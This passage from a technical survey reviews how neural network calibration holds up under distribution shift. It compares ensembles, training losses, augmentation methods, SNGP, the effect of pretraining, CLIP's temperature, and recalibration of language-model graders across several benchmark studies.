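Most networks today start from pretrained weights, which makes it harder to obtain ensemble members that disagree. Seligmann and colleagues compared Bayesian methods on six datasets from WILDS, five of which involved fine-tuning a pretrained network. They also built ensembles of Bayesian networks. They reported accuracy minus mean confidence alongside the ECE to distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

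With convolutional networks for images, ensembles were more accurate and generally better calibrated than single approximations, even though all members started from the same pretrained network and initially differed only in the last layer. Ensembles of Bayesian networks were only slightly better than ordinary ensembles. When single models were already well calibrated, ensembles tended to be underconfident. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, for example, the Laplace approximation was the best calibrated single method, but an ensemble of Laplace approximations was the most underconfident ensemble.

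On two text tasks, detecting toxic comments and predicting the star ratings of reviews by new users, ensembles brought almost no benefit. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members converged to nearly the same solution because they started from the same weights, which would leave little disagreement to average. Both tasks used DistilBERT, a small language model, so the failure may be specific to it. Variational inference gave the highest accuracy on both tasks, but on the reviews it was more overconfident than ordinary training. SWAG was the least confident method on both tasks and was underconfident on the reviews.

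The Laplace approximation also gave mixed results. *Laplace Redux* (2021) had found it much better calibrated than a single network on five WILDS datasets, and competitive with temperature scaling and ensembles, especially on shifted data. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests, it did well on the wildlife photographs, but on satellite images from later years and microscope images from new experiments it tended to be overconfident and was less accurate than most other methods.

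### Frozen satellite-image encoders

*Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026) covers a setting with even less room for disagreement. Its 16 encoders turn satellite images into features and stay frozen, so training changes only a linear classifier on top. Eight encoders were pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs; the last is an untrained baseline. The tests simulate cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five severities on four classification datasets.

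At the middle cloud severity, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, while confidence fell much less. The table gives the average ECE at that severity. The ensemble figures are calculated from the reported changes for each encoder.

| Encoders learned from | No recalibration | Source temperature | Ensemble of five classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | 0.400 | 0.403 | 0.36 |
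| Ordinary photographs | 0.241 | 0.251 | 0.23 |

Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, did not help either group. Ensembles helped a little but unevenly, lowering the ECE by at most 0.09 for any encoder. For the Prithvi encoder, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.03 at the middle severity and raised it by 0.03 at the highest. Some of these differences may not come from averaging, because the ensemble members were trained with a different optimiser from the single classifier.

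The five classifiers all receive the same features, so they can differ only in how they map those features to classes. The satellite encoders' features also changed little under corruption. On a similarity scale where 1 means that the arrangement of the images in feature space is unchanged, they averaged 0.82, compared with 0.61 for encoders trained on photographs. Encoders whose features changed less tended to have larger increases in ECE. Such features give a classifier, or an ensemble of five, little indication that the input is corrupted. The link between stable features and larger ECE increases is only a correlation, and one encoder, Panopticon, had stable features but made the fewest overconfident errors.

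Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process had a larger effect. A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that learns a distribution over functions instead of a single function. The change roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. The Gaussian process was also harder to train, and an initial version gave unstable results for several encoders.

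Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common severe cloud is. At the highest severity, the 16 linear classifiers had an average ECE of about 0.50. If the Gaussian process halves this, it lowers the calibration error averaged over clean and cloudy images once more than about 22% of images are severely clouded. However, accuracy at that severity is only about 15%, so even well-calibrated confidence scores would mostly be useful for rejecting predictions.

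## Corruption benchmarks: losses and augmentation during training

Changing how a single network trains can also lower its confidence, and usually takes less compute than training several networks. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the NLL of the true class, which keeps falling as the predicted probability of that class approaches 1. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) tracked a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 and found that its NLL on test images rose late in training. The rise came entirely from misclassified images, because the network kept growing more confident in its wrong answers.

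### Losses that discourage high confidence

Three common losses reduce how strongly training pushes probabilities toward 1. In the table, $\hat p_y$ is the probability of the true class, $y_k$ is 1 for that class and 0 for the others, and $H$ is the entropy of the prediction. The last column gives the predicted probability of the majority class that minimises the expected loss in a two-class example. In this example, the network cannot distinguish between the inputs in a group, and 90% of them belong to the majority class.

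| Loss | Formula | Strength | Best output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log\hat p_y$ | – | 0.90 |
| Label smoothing | $-\sum_k\bigl[(1-\lambda)y_k+\lambda/K\bigr]\log\hat p_k$ | $\lambda=0.05$ | 0.88 |
| Entropy regularisation | $-\log\hat p_y-\alpha H(\hat{\mathbf p})$ | $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.88 |
| Focal loss | $-(1-\hat p_y)^\gamma\log\hat p_y$ | $\gamma=3$ | 0.65 |

With label smoothing at $\lambda=0.05$ and ten classes, the loss on an image is lowest when the true class gets a probability of 0.955. Entropy regularisation rewards uncertain predictions, the opposite of the entropy minimisation used in domain adaptation.

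Focal loss reduces the influence of images that the network classifies confidently. With $\gamma=3$, an image produces 38% of the gradient it would under cross-entropy when the network gives its true class a probability of 0.5, and 0.4% when that probability is 0.9.

Mukhoti and colleagues note that focal loss is not a proper loss in general, and the 0.65 in the table is an example of how far it can move a predicted probability from the true one. In practice the error is usually smaller, because large networks can memorise individual training labels. For a memorised image, both focal loss and cross-entropy are lowest at a probability of 1, but focal loss pushes the network there much less strongly, which offsets some of the usual overconfidence.

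### Mixup and AugMix

Mixup uses one random weight $m$ to blend both the images and the labels:

$$\tilde x=m\,x_i+(1-m)\,x_j,\qquad \tilde{\mathbf y}=m\,\mathbf y_i+(1-m)\,\mathbf y_j$$

*On Mixup Training* (2019) reported early on that this improves the calibration of image classifiers.

AugMix, from Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, works as follows:

1. Make three altered copies of an image, applying one to three random operations to each, such as rotation or a reduction in the number of colour levels.
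2. Average the copies with random weights, then blend the result with the original image.
3. Repeat the process to get a second augmented version.
4. Train on the original image with its ordinary label, and add a penalty when the predictions for the original and the two augmented versions differ.

The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average divergence of the three predictions from their mean. It is zero when all three are identical, no matter how confident they are.

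Hendrycks and colleagues compared the methods on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. They measured the root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin and so gives more weight to large gaps than ECE does. These are averages over four network designs:

| Training | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| Mixup | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| Adversarial training | 11.0% | 11.9% |
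| AugMix | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Adversarial training uses images altered to fool the network. Like Mixup, it halved calibration error on corrupted images but roughly doubled it on clean ones. It also raised classification error on clean images from 5% to 17%. AugMix improved calibration on both clean and corrupted images.

### Why lower confidence can look like robustness

A network that is less confident about everything can look better calibrated under shift without being any better at recognising a corrupted image. Suppose two networks are both right on 95% of clean images and 75% of corrupted ones:

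| | Mean confidence on clean images | Mean confidence on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.96 (gap 0.01) | 0.90 (gap 0.15) |
| Network B | 0.86 (gap 0.09) | 0.80 (gap 0.05) |

Network B is 0.10 less confident than network A on both clean and corrupted images. The confidence of both networks falls by only 0.06 when accuracy falls by 0.20, so neither adjusts enough to the corruption. B would still score better in a test on corrupted images alone. On a mix of clean and corrupted images, B has the smaller average gap between confidence and accuracy only when more than 44% of the images are corrupted.

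Fitting a temperature on clean images is a useful check. It would remove most of B's apparent advantage, as it would for the Mixup ensembles described earlier, but a network whose confidence falls along with its accuracy would keep its advantage.

### Frequency-aware gradient rectification

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, try to improve calibration under shift without worsening it on the source. They argue that shifts mainly change fine detail in images, which networks often use as a shortcut. Removing some of this detail during training should make a network rely more on shapes, but it can also make the network underconfident on ordinary images. Their method therefore combines filtering with a constraint on source calibration. For CIFAR, it works like this:

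1. Train the network normally for 200 of 350 passes through the data.
2. In each later pass, choose a random 5% of the training images and apply a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail. The filter splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into frequencies, and coarsely rounds these using the tables from JPEG compression.
3. Compute the main gradient $g_{\text{main}}$, which is the gradient of the classification loss on a batch that can include filtered images. The loss is a variant of focal loss called dual focal loss, which also takes account of the most likely wrong class.
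4. Compute the calibration gradient $g_{\text{cal}}$ on a batch of unfiltered training images. Its loss is a version of ECE with soft-edged bins, like those in the expectation consistency loss.
5. If $g_{\text{main}}\cdot g_{\text{cal}}\ge0$, update the network with the main gradient. Otherwise, the two conflict, and the update uses
$$g=g_{\text{main}}-\frac{g_{\text{main}}\cdot g_{\text{cal}}}{\lVert g_{\text{cal}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{cal}}$$

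For example, if $g_{\text{main}}=(3,-1)$ and $g_{\text{cal}}=(0,1)$, their dot product is $-1$ and the corrected gradient is $(3,0)$. The correction removes only the part of the update that would have increased the calibration loss.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a small step size $\eta$,

$$L_{\text{cal}}(\theta-\eta g)\le L_{\text{cal}}(\theta)+O(\eta^2)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. To first order, a step does not increase the calibration loss on the batch that supplied the calibration gradient. The small second-order terms can still add up over tens of thousands of steps. The CIFAR experiments also used momentum, which adds earlier gradients to each update, so the actual step can differ from the one in the proof. Even if the loss never rose on the training images, calibration could get worse on new source images, and the guarantee does not cover the target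 at all.

The table gives the ECE of a DenseNet-121 network under several training methods. The corrupted results are averages over 15 corruptions at five severities. In Camelyon17, the network has to detect tumours in tissue images, and the test images come from a new hospital. "Rescaled" means after temperature scaling on source data.

| Training | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Rescaled | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Rescaled | Corrupted Tiny-ImageNet | Camelyon17 |
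|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 23.5% | 17.2% | 41.2% | 13.3% | 25.8% | 12.2% |
| Label smoothing | 16.4% | 18.4% | 19.5% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 8.3% |
| Mixup | 14.8% | 17.8% | 12.4% | 16.3% | 11.8% | 2.6% |
| AugMix | 11.0% | 8.5% | 16.1% | 7.8% | 22.6% | 17.0% |
| Focal loss | 13.6% | 15.0% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 15.4% | 6.3% |
| Dual focal loss | 16.2% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 13.1% | 2.7% |
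| Gradient rectification | 9.0% | 9.9% | 8.5% | 7.6% | 12.4% | 2.4% |

Without rescaling, label smoothing and Mixup look much better than cross-entropy on both CIFAR sets. After rescaling, they are slightly worse, so their benefit came mostly from lower confidence overall. AugMix and gradient rectification keep a clear advantage on CIFAR-10, which suggests they improve how confidence responds to corruption.

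AugMix did badly on Tiny-ImageNet and Camelyon17, where its accuracy was also about 10 and 16 percentage points lower than cross-entropy's. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that it improved accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images, so its default settings may have suited these datasets poorly.

On Camelyon17, gradient rectification was only slightly better than Mixup or dual focal loss. Zhang and colleagues report an ECE of 2.4% for it in the main comparison but 1.1% in a separate test of the method's components. That 1.3-point gap is larger than the method's advantage over Mixup or dual focal loss. With a vision transformer, gradient rectification had an ECE of 10.1%, compared with 9.2% for dual focal loss alone and 16.3% for cross-entropy.

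Gradient rectification generally gave good calibration on source data. On clean CIFAR-10 images, its ECE was between 0.7% and 1.2% for four network designs, compared with 3.5% to 4.6% for cross-entropy. On clean CIFAR-100 images, however, DenseNet-121 had an ECE of 3.3% with gradient rectification and 2.0% with dual focal loss alone, so the constraint did not always preserve the calibration of the underlying loss.

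In tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 network, filtering alone gave an ECE of 11.5% on clean images and 9.8% on corrupted ones, while the projection alone gave 2.2% and 18.6%. Together they gave 0.7% and 6.8%. Adding the calibration loss to the main loss with a tuned weight came fairly close, at 1.7% and 7.9%. In another set of runs, the ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images rose from 7.8% with batches of 32 to 14.8% with batches of 512.

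### A distance-aware single network

The final layer of an ordinary classifier can be very confident about an image that lies far from all the training data, as long as it also lies far from the decision boundary. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, address this with the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which makes two changes to the network:

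- Spectral normalisation limits how much each hidden layer can stretch its input. In networks whose layers add small changes to their input, this helps to keep distant images distant in the features.
- A Gaussian process replaces the final layer and gives each logit a mean and a variance. The variance grows as an image's features move away from those of the training images.

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) writes the distribution of the logits as

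$$\mathcal N\bigl(B\phi(x),\;\phi(x)^\top(\Psi^\top\Psi+I)^{-1}\phi(x)\,I_K\bigr),\qquad \phi(x)=\cos\bigl(Wh(x)+b\bigr)$$

where $h(x)$ are the network's features, $W$ and $b$ are random and fixed, $B$ is learned, and $\Psi$ contains the transformed features $\phi$ of the training images. The network then divides the mean logits by a number that grows with the variance $v(x)$, approximately $\sqrt{1+c\,v(x)}$ for a constant $c$. This gives each image its own temperature, much as density-aware calibration does, but in a single run and without a stored set of training features.

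The motivation is a worst-case argument that if the labels of unfamiliar inputs could be anything, the safest prediction for them gives every class the same probability. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is conservative. Networks still classify most corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, so uniform predictions would be far too cautious for those images.

They tested both changes separately and together. The table gives the ECE, with ten networks in each ensemble:

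| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2.8% | 15.3% | 10.7% | 25.8% | 3.2% | 10.3% |
| Spectral normalisation only | 2.7% | 15.0% | 11.1% | 26.8% | 7.9% | 7.4% |
| Gaussian process only | 1.7% | 10.0% | 3.4% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 4.9% |
| SNGP (both) | 1.7% | 9.9% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 1.3% | 4.5% |
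| Deep ensemble | 1.1% | 9.2% | 4.1% | 14.6% | 1.7% | 4.7% |

SNGP improved calibration on both clean and corrupted images. It lowered the NLL on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 2.66 to 1.92 with no loss of accuracy. Nearly all of the gain on images came from the Gaussian process. Spectral normalisation, which is meant to preserve distances, added little, so it is unclear how much the method's success depends on distance-awareness. Combining the two mattered more in a test on chatbot requests, some of which fell outside the known categories. The ECE was 2.4% for an ordinary network, 7.5% with the Gaussian process alone and 1.4% with both changes.

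*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still counts SNGP among the strongest single-model methods, but notes that it does not capture uncertainty that appears as disagreement between separately trained networks. A Gaussian process can also worsen calibration on clean data, as it did for the frozen satellite-image encoders.

### What corruption benchmarks can show

Corruption benchmarks let researchers control the severity, so they can see at what point calibration fails. Every corrupted image keeps the label of the original, so researchers can also measure calibration on large samples without collecting new labels.

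The benchmarks also favour methods that lower confidence, because nearly all corruptions make images harder to classify. They include no case like the more precise laboratory in the blood-test example, where the classifier became underconfident. They also omit changes in class proportions and in the meaning of a label.

Another problem is that the test corruptions may resemble the training augmentation. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded noise, blur, contrast and other operations that overlap with the benchmark from their training augmentation. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) showed that this precaution is not enough. For example, averaging several shifted copies of an image produces an effect much like motion blur, even without a blur operation.

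One study trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple augmentation operations and measured how close the nearest augmented sample came to each corruption in a network's features. Errors were generally lower when the augmentations were closer, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. In a related experiment, a very small share of similar training images brought most of the benefit.

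Mintun and colleagues then built a new benchmark from ten corruptions unlike the original ones but about equally hard for a network with ordinary training. That network's error rate was 27% on both benchmarks. With AugMix, the error rate was 11.1% on the original CIFAR-10 corruptions and 16.0% on the new ones. AugMix still helped with unfamiliar corruptions, but less than results on the original benchmark had suggested. These results cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether AugMix's calibration benefit also shrinks.

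The same concern applies to gradient rectification. Its filter uses JPEG tables, and JPEG compression is one of the 15 test corruptions. Blur and pixelation also remove fine detail. Separate results for each corruption, or a test on Mintun and colleagues' new set, would show how much of the improvement depends on this similarity.

Networks pretrained on web images have already seen many of the corruptions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) reports that LAION, a large collection of web images, contains noisy, blurred and compressed pictures similar to the ImageNet corruptions. It introduces six distortions that are more artificial, such as mosaics made of other pictures and grids of uneven brightness. Differences in accuracy among 58 vision models were much clearer on these distortions than on the older corruptions. A pretrained network may therefore stay calibrated on the older benchmark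 only because it saw similar images during training.

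## Natural-shift benchmarks and the effect of pretraining

Blurring an image may not affect calibration in the same way as a new scanner or a new group of patients. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore tested calibration mostly on natural shifts, using eight image classification tasks:

| Task | Classes | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | some subtypes of each class | other subtypes |
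| Entity30 | 30 | some subtypes of each class | other subtypes |
| Tumours in tissue (CameLyon) | 2 | three hospitals | two hospitals that stain tissue differently |
| Disease on chest X-rays | 2 | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | US images | French and Indian images |
| Breast density | 4 | one scanner's standard images | five other scanners and another image type |
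| Wildlife | 182 | known camera locations | new camera locations |
| DomainNet | 345 | photographs | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, sketches |

The class proportions also change in the last two tasks and in the X-ray and eye tasks, and none of the calibrators in the study corrects for this.

For each task, Roschewitz and colleagues trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned four large pretrained image encoders, plus a biomedical one for the four medical tasks. They trained each network under five schemes (cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation), for a total of 420 models. They then applied ten post-hoc calibrators, several of them variants of the same method, and measured ECE and Brier score on source and target.

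### Training losses

Without post-hoc recalibration, the combined scheme gave the best probabilities on the target. Among networks trained from scratch, it had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Balanced accuracy, the average recall over classes, was about the same for all five schemes, so the gain came from calibration. Roschewitz and colleagues set the strength of each loss using only source calibration, so the test was fair.

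Neither loss was as consistent alone. A likely reason is that the combination simply lowers confidence further. In the earlier two-class example, where 90% of a group belongs to one class, label smoothing and entropy regularisation each lower the best output from 0.90 to 0.88, and together they lower it to 0.86.

After post-hoc recalibration, no training loss consistently beat cross-entropy. Label smoothing and Mixup similarly lost their advantage on corrupted CIFAR images once Zhang and colleagues had rescaled every network on clean images. The combined scheme is therefore mainly useful when nobody will recalibrate the network. Its raw probabilities under shift did not differ significantly from those from any calibrator that used unrelated images.

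### Unrelated images and distances

Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set improved target calibration on all eight tasks, as measured by both ECE and Brier score. When all the calibrators could use these images, the differences between them were not significant, even with Kim and Kwon's energy method included.

The texture photographs helped with mammograms as well as with ordinary photographs, although they look much less like mammograms. This fits the earlier explanation that unrelated images mainly raise the temperature for every input. If the method worked by training the calibrator to detect shifted images, the choice of unrelated images should matter more.

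The significance test compares the methods' ranks over 48 combinations of task and network design. Results from six designs trained on the same task are not independent, so the evidence is closer to eight separate cases than to 48. Ranks also don't show how large a difference is, and failing to find a difference does not prove that two methods are equally good.

Density-aware calibration, which raises the temperature for images far from the training data, helped substantially on breast density, made little difference on Living17, Entity30 and chest X-rays, and made two other calibrators worse on the tissue images. These mixed results are the clearest disagreement with the corruption benchmarks, where the method improved average ECE for all 12 networks that Tomani and colleagues tested. Severe blur or noise moves an image away from the training data and also makes it harder to classify, but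 a new staining protocol can change an image's colours without making the tumour harder to recognise.

An average over all eight tasks would hide both the gain on breast density and the harm on tissue images. The results for single tasks are also averages over network designs and target sets. For breast density, the six target sets range from 498 images to more than 108,000. In DomainNet, a method could lower the ECE by ten percentage points on quick drawings and raise it by one point on each of the other four image types. The average would still improve by 1.2 points, but the method would make calibration worse for someone who needs to classify paintings.

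### Better on the target, worse on the source

On five of the eight tasks, lower calibration error on the target tended to come with higher error on the source. The exceptions were breast density, wildlife and DomainNet. The pattern was clearest for ECE and for calibrators that used unrelated images.

Some trade-off is unavoidable for a calibrator that uses only confidence, because the same confidence can need different corrections on source and target. The energy method could avoid this because it gives each image its own temperature, but it still showed the trade-off, which suggests that energy did not separate source from target images well enough.

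The right choice then depends on how often the shift occurs. A hospital that has replaced all its scanners needs good calibration only on the new ones, but one with a single new scanner among many could be better off with the ordinary source temperature.

### Calibrating before or after averaging

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles from random sets of three trained classifiers. These ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever calibrator they used, and the improvement was even clearer in Brier score. This agrees with the results of most of the corruption benchmarks. Members could differ in design or in the encoder they started from, so their predictions had more room to differ than in Seligmann and colleagues' text tasks, where every member started from the same pretrained weights.

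Fitting a temperature to each ensemble member before averaging gave lower ECE on the target than fitting one temperature after averaging. On the source, fitting after averaging gave lower ECE for five tasks: Living17, Entity30, breast density, eye disease and chest X-rays.

A possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that averaging makes the ensemble underconfident, which partly cancels the overconfidence that shift usually causes. Rahaman and Thiery proved for two classes that an average of differing calibrated classifiers is underconfident on the source. A temperature fitted after averaging removes that underconfidence, so it can no longer offset the overconfidence under shift.

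The earlier pair of medical tests illustrates this. On the source, each test is right 80% of the time and each classifier reports 0.8, but when the two agree they are right 94% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 fitted after averaging corrects this exactly. Now suppose that on the target each test is right only 65% of the time, but the classifiers still report 0.8:

| | Accuracy when they agree | Members calibrated first | Temperature fitted after averaging |
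|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 94% | reports 0.80, ECE 0.10 | reports 0.94, ECE 0 |
| Target | 78% | reports 0.80, ECE 0.01 | reports 0.94, ECE 0.09 |

Whether to calibrate the members before averaging depends on how severe the shift is. In this example, doing so gives the lower ECE only once their accuracy falls below about 72%. If each member were still right 75% of the time, fitting the temperature after averaging would give an ECE of 0.03, against 0.06 for calibrating the members first.

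This would also explain why fitting a temperature after averaging the members' predictions helped on noisy CIFAR-10 images, where Rahaman and Thiery's Mixup-trained ensemble was still underconfident.

Unrelated images often harmed the ensembles, raising target ECE on the eye, breast and tissue tasks and harming source calibration even more. If each member in the example reported 0.70 instead of 0.80, the ensemble's ECE would rise from 0.01 to 0.04 on the target and from 0.10 to 0.16 on the source. This explanation does not cover the harm that unrelated images also did when Roschewitz and colleagues used them after averaging.

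On all eight tasks, ensembles trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation had much better raw probabilities under shift than ensembles trained with cross-entropy, but their source ECE was worse on five.

### Separating calibration from accuracy

Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from pretrained encoders were better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, regardless of the calibrator used. Ensembles of fine-tuned classifiers, each with its own temperature, gave the best results overall. Recalibration was still useful after pretraining, since adding unrelated images improved the calibration of single fine-tuned classifiers.

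In a test of whether size explained the difference, a vision transformer that started from DINOv2, an encoder trained on unlabelled images, was better calibrated than one of the same size trained from scratch. Among networks trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse with size.

The fine-tuned classifiers were also more accurate, and this alone can lower ECE. If a classifier is overconfident at every confidence level, then

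$$\mathrm{ECE}=\text{mean confidence}-\text{accuracy}\le 1-\text{accuracy}$$

If a network is overconfident in every confidence bin, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate. The ECE can therefore be as high as 35% at 65% accuracy, but no higher than 13% at 87% accuracy. A more accurate network can thus have a lower ECE even if it is just as confident in its mistakes.

Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, tried to separate differences in calibration from differences in accuracy. They tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet, corrupted ImageNet and three natural variants. They fitted a straight line that predicts Brier score from error rate, then compared how far each classifier lay from the line. The differences between families were much like those in expected calibration error (ECE), so accuracy did not explain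 all of them. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, neither of which uses convolutions, were among the best calibrated.

Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs but better calibrated under shift. The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration on the source data. After temperature scaling, one network design had an ECE of 1.85% with 1.3 million pretraining images, 1.82% with 12.8 million and 1.85% with 300 million. Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more for calibration than size or pretraining.

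They also found that the number of bins could reverse the apparent relation between accuracy and ECE. Sampling noise inflates ECE less for accurate classifiers, so using many bins overstates how well calibrated they are relative to less accurate ones. Studies that relate ECE to accuracy across many networks need to rule out this effect.

A more accurate classifier may be the better choice even when it is worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues compared two networks on a task where a classifier can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The more accurate network's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. It had the lower total penalty even when both networks declined up to 70% of the images.

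### Choosing a pretrained network

In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pretrained networks on collections such as PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, holding out one domain from each for testing. Larger networks and those pretrained on more data generally had lower ECE and higher accuracy on the held-out domain. ECE fell almost linearly with the logarithm of network size.

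This is compatible with Minderer and colleagues' finding about pretraining data, which concerned calibration on the source after temperature scaling. But much of the improvement Naganuma and colleagues found could come from higher accuracy. On Office-Home, the best pretrained network was 87% accurate, compared with 65% for a standard 50-layer network trained with the best available method for new domains. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, average overconfidence could be at most 13 points for the pretrained network and 35 for the standard one. Naganuma and colleagues warn that low ECE means little when accuracy is low, but they did not compare networks of equal accuracy.

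EfficientNets, VGG networks and MLP-Mixers were exceptions to the trend. EfficientNets, whose designers had used an automatic search to maximise ImageNet accuracy, transferred less well than that accuracy suggested and became worse calibrated on new domains. Minderer and colleagues had found MLP-Mixers well calibrated on variants of ImageNet, so a network family's calibration on its pretraining task may not carry over to fine-tuning.

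The evidence on whether weight decay, which penalises large weights during fine-tuning, improves calibration is unclear. Naganuma and colleagues write in one place that more weight decay improves calibration, and in another that the same results show no clear trend.

The choice of target domain can also hide differences in calibration between networks. On tissue images from one held-out hospital, every network exceeded 90% accuracy and had an ECE near zero. Zhang and colleagues had measured an ECE of 12.2% for an ordinary network on the same collection. Pretraining, the choice of hospital or both could explain the gap.

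### Networks that start out underconfident

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found instead that three newer image networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 3.8%. A temperature fitted on source data lowered the ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively.

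The newer networks' raw calibration often improved under shift. On ImageNetV2, their ECE fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while the older networks' ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. The same thing happened on corrupted images, which contradicts the usual finding that calibration error grows with corruption severity.

The cause is probably the same kind of cancellation as in ensembles. Suppose a network's confidence is 9 points too low on the source, and a shift lowers accuracy by 10 points more than it lowers confidence. The raw network is then overconfident by only 1 point on the shifted data. A temperature that corrects the source error leaves it overconfident there by about 10 points.

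EVA behaved similarly. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 1.8 points at the second-highest corruption severity and by 3.4 points at the highest. Recalibration also worsened EVA's calibration on ImageNetV2, where the shift is fairly mild. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNetV2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a 50-layer network misclassified them. ImageNet-A is therefore an unfair test of that network, which was one of the older ones in the comparison.

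Even so, the newer networks had lower ECE than the older ones after recalibration, so recalibrating did not cancel their whole advantage.

The pattern did not hold after fine-tuning on medical images. On corrupted photographs of skin lesions, ECE rose along with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, though ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE. The study attributes the robustness on ImageNet to pretraining on very large collections of similar images. Convolutional networks were also better calibrated than transformers on all four unshifted medical datasets, the reverse of Minderer and colleagues' result on ImageNet.

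Pretraining on images from the same field as the task does not guarantee good calibration either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the encoders pretrained on satellite images had an ECE of 0.40 under simulated cloud.

### Vision-language models

CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, can classify images without training on the task. It compares an image with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. Minderer and colleagues found it well calibrated for its accuracy. However, *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its probabilities are almost uniform and therefore badly underconfident.

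The scale of the logits can explain the difference. Li and colleagues applied softmax to the raw similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, whereas CLIP normally multiplies them by a large learned factor first. If the right class has a similarity of 0.30 and each of 99 others has 0.20, softmax gives the right class a probability of 0.011 without a factor and 0.996 with a factor of 100. The factor acts as an inverse temperature, so any statement about CLIP's calibration depends on it. Li and colleagues add that a temperature tuned on source labels often fails to transfer. They instead choose the temperature that brings CLIP's predictions closest to those of a second classifier on the unlabeled target images, although that classifier may also be overconfident on those images.

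When Naganuma and colleagues tested CLIP without fine-tuning, ECE rose with the size of the image encoder, although they compared only three encoders.

CLIP's average calibration error can also be misleading because it hides differences between datasets. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP without fine-tuning had an average ECE of 4.4% on classes from ten image collections, but the ECE for individual collections ranged from 1.6% on common objects to 9.1% on satellite images.

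Fine-tuning can disturb this calibration, particularly on classes not in the fine-tuning data. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by setting each image's temperature according to how much fine-tuning changed its logits. It needs no further training, and it improved calibration on both familiar and new classes across 11 datasets and five fine-tuning methods. The correction assumes that the change in logits indicates how reliable the prediction is, so it would miss a shift that misleads both the original and fine-tuned networks in the same way.

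### Language models that grade answers

Afrin and Shihab tested recalibration on language models that grade answers by stating the probability that each is correct. They moved each model between eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, coding and reading comprehension. The table covers 448 transfers with eight small models. Its Brier scores are calculated from the reported average changes. Always stating a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25.

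| Recalibration | Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.414 | – |
| Label-shift correction | 0.437 | 49% |
| Platt scaling, source labels | 0.362 | 34% |
| Temperature, source labels | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature, labels from the seven other tasks | 0.251 | 17% |
| Temperature, 16 target labels | 0.243 | 9% |

A temperature fitted on source data removed most of the excess error, but the result was still slightly worse than answering 0.5 every time, which gives an error of 0.25. Only 16 target labels brought the average error below that level. The models' scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, so recalibration helped mainly by reducing overconfidence.

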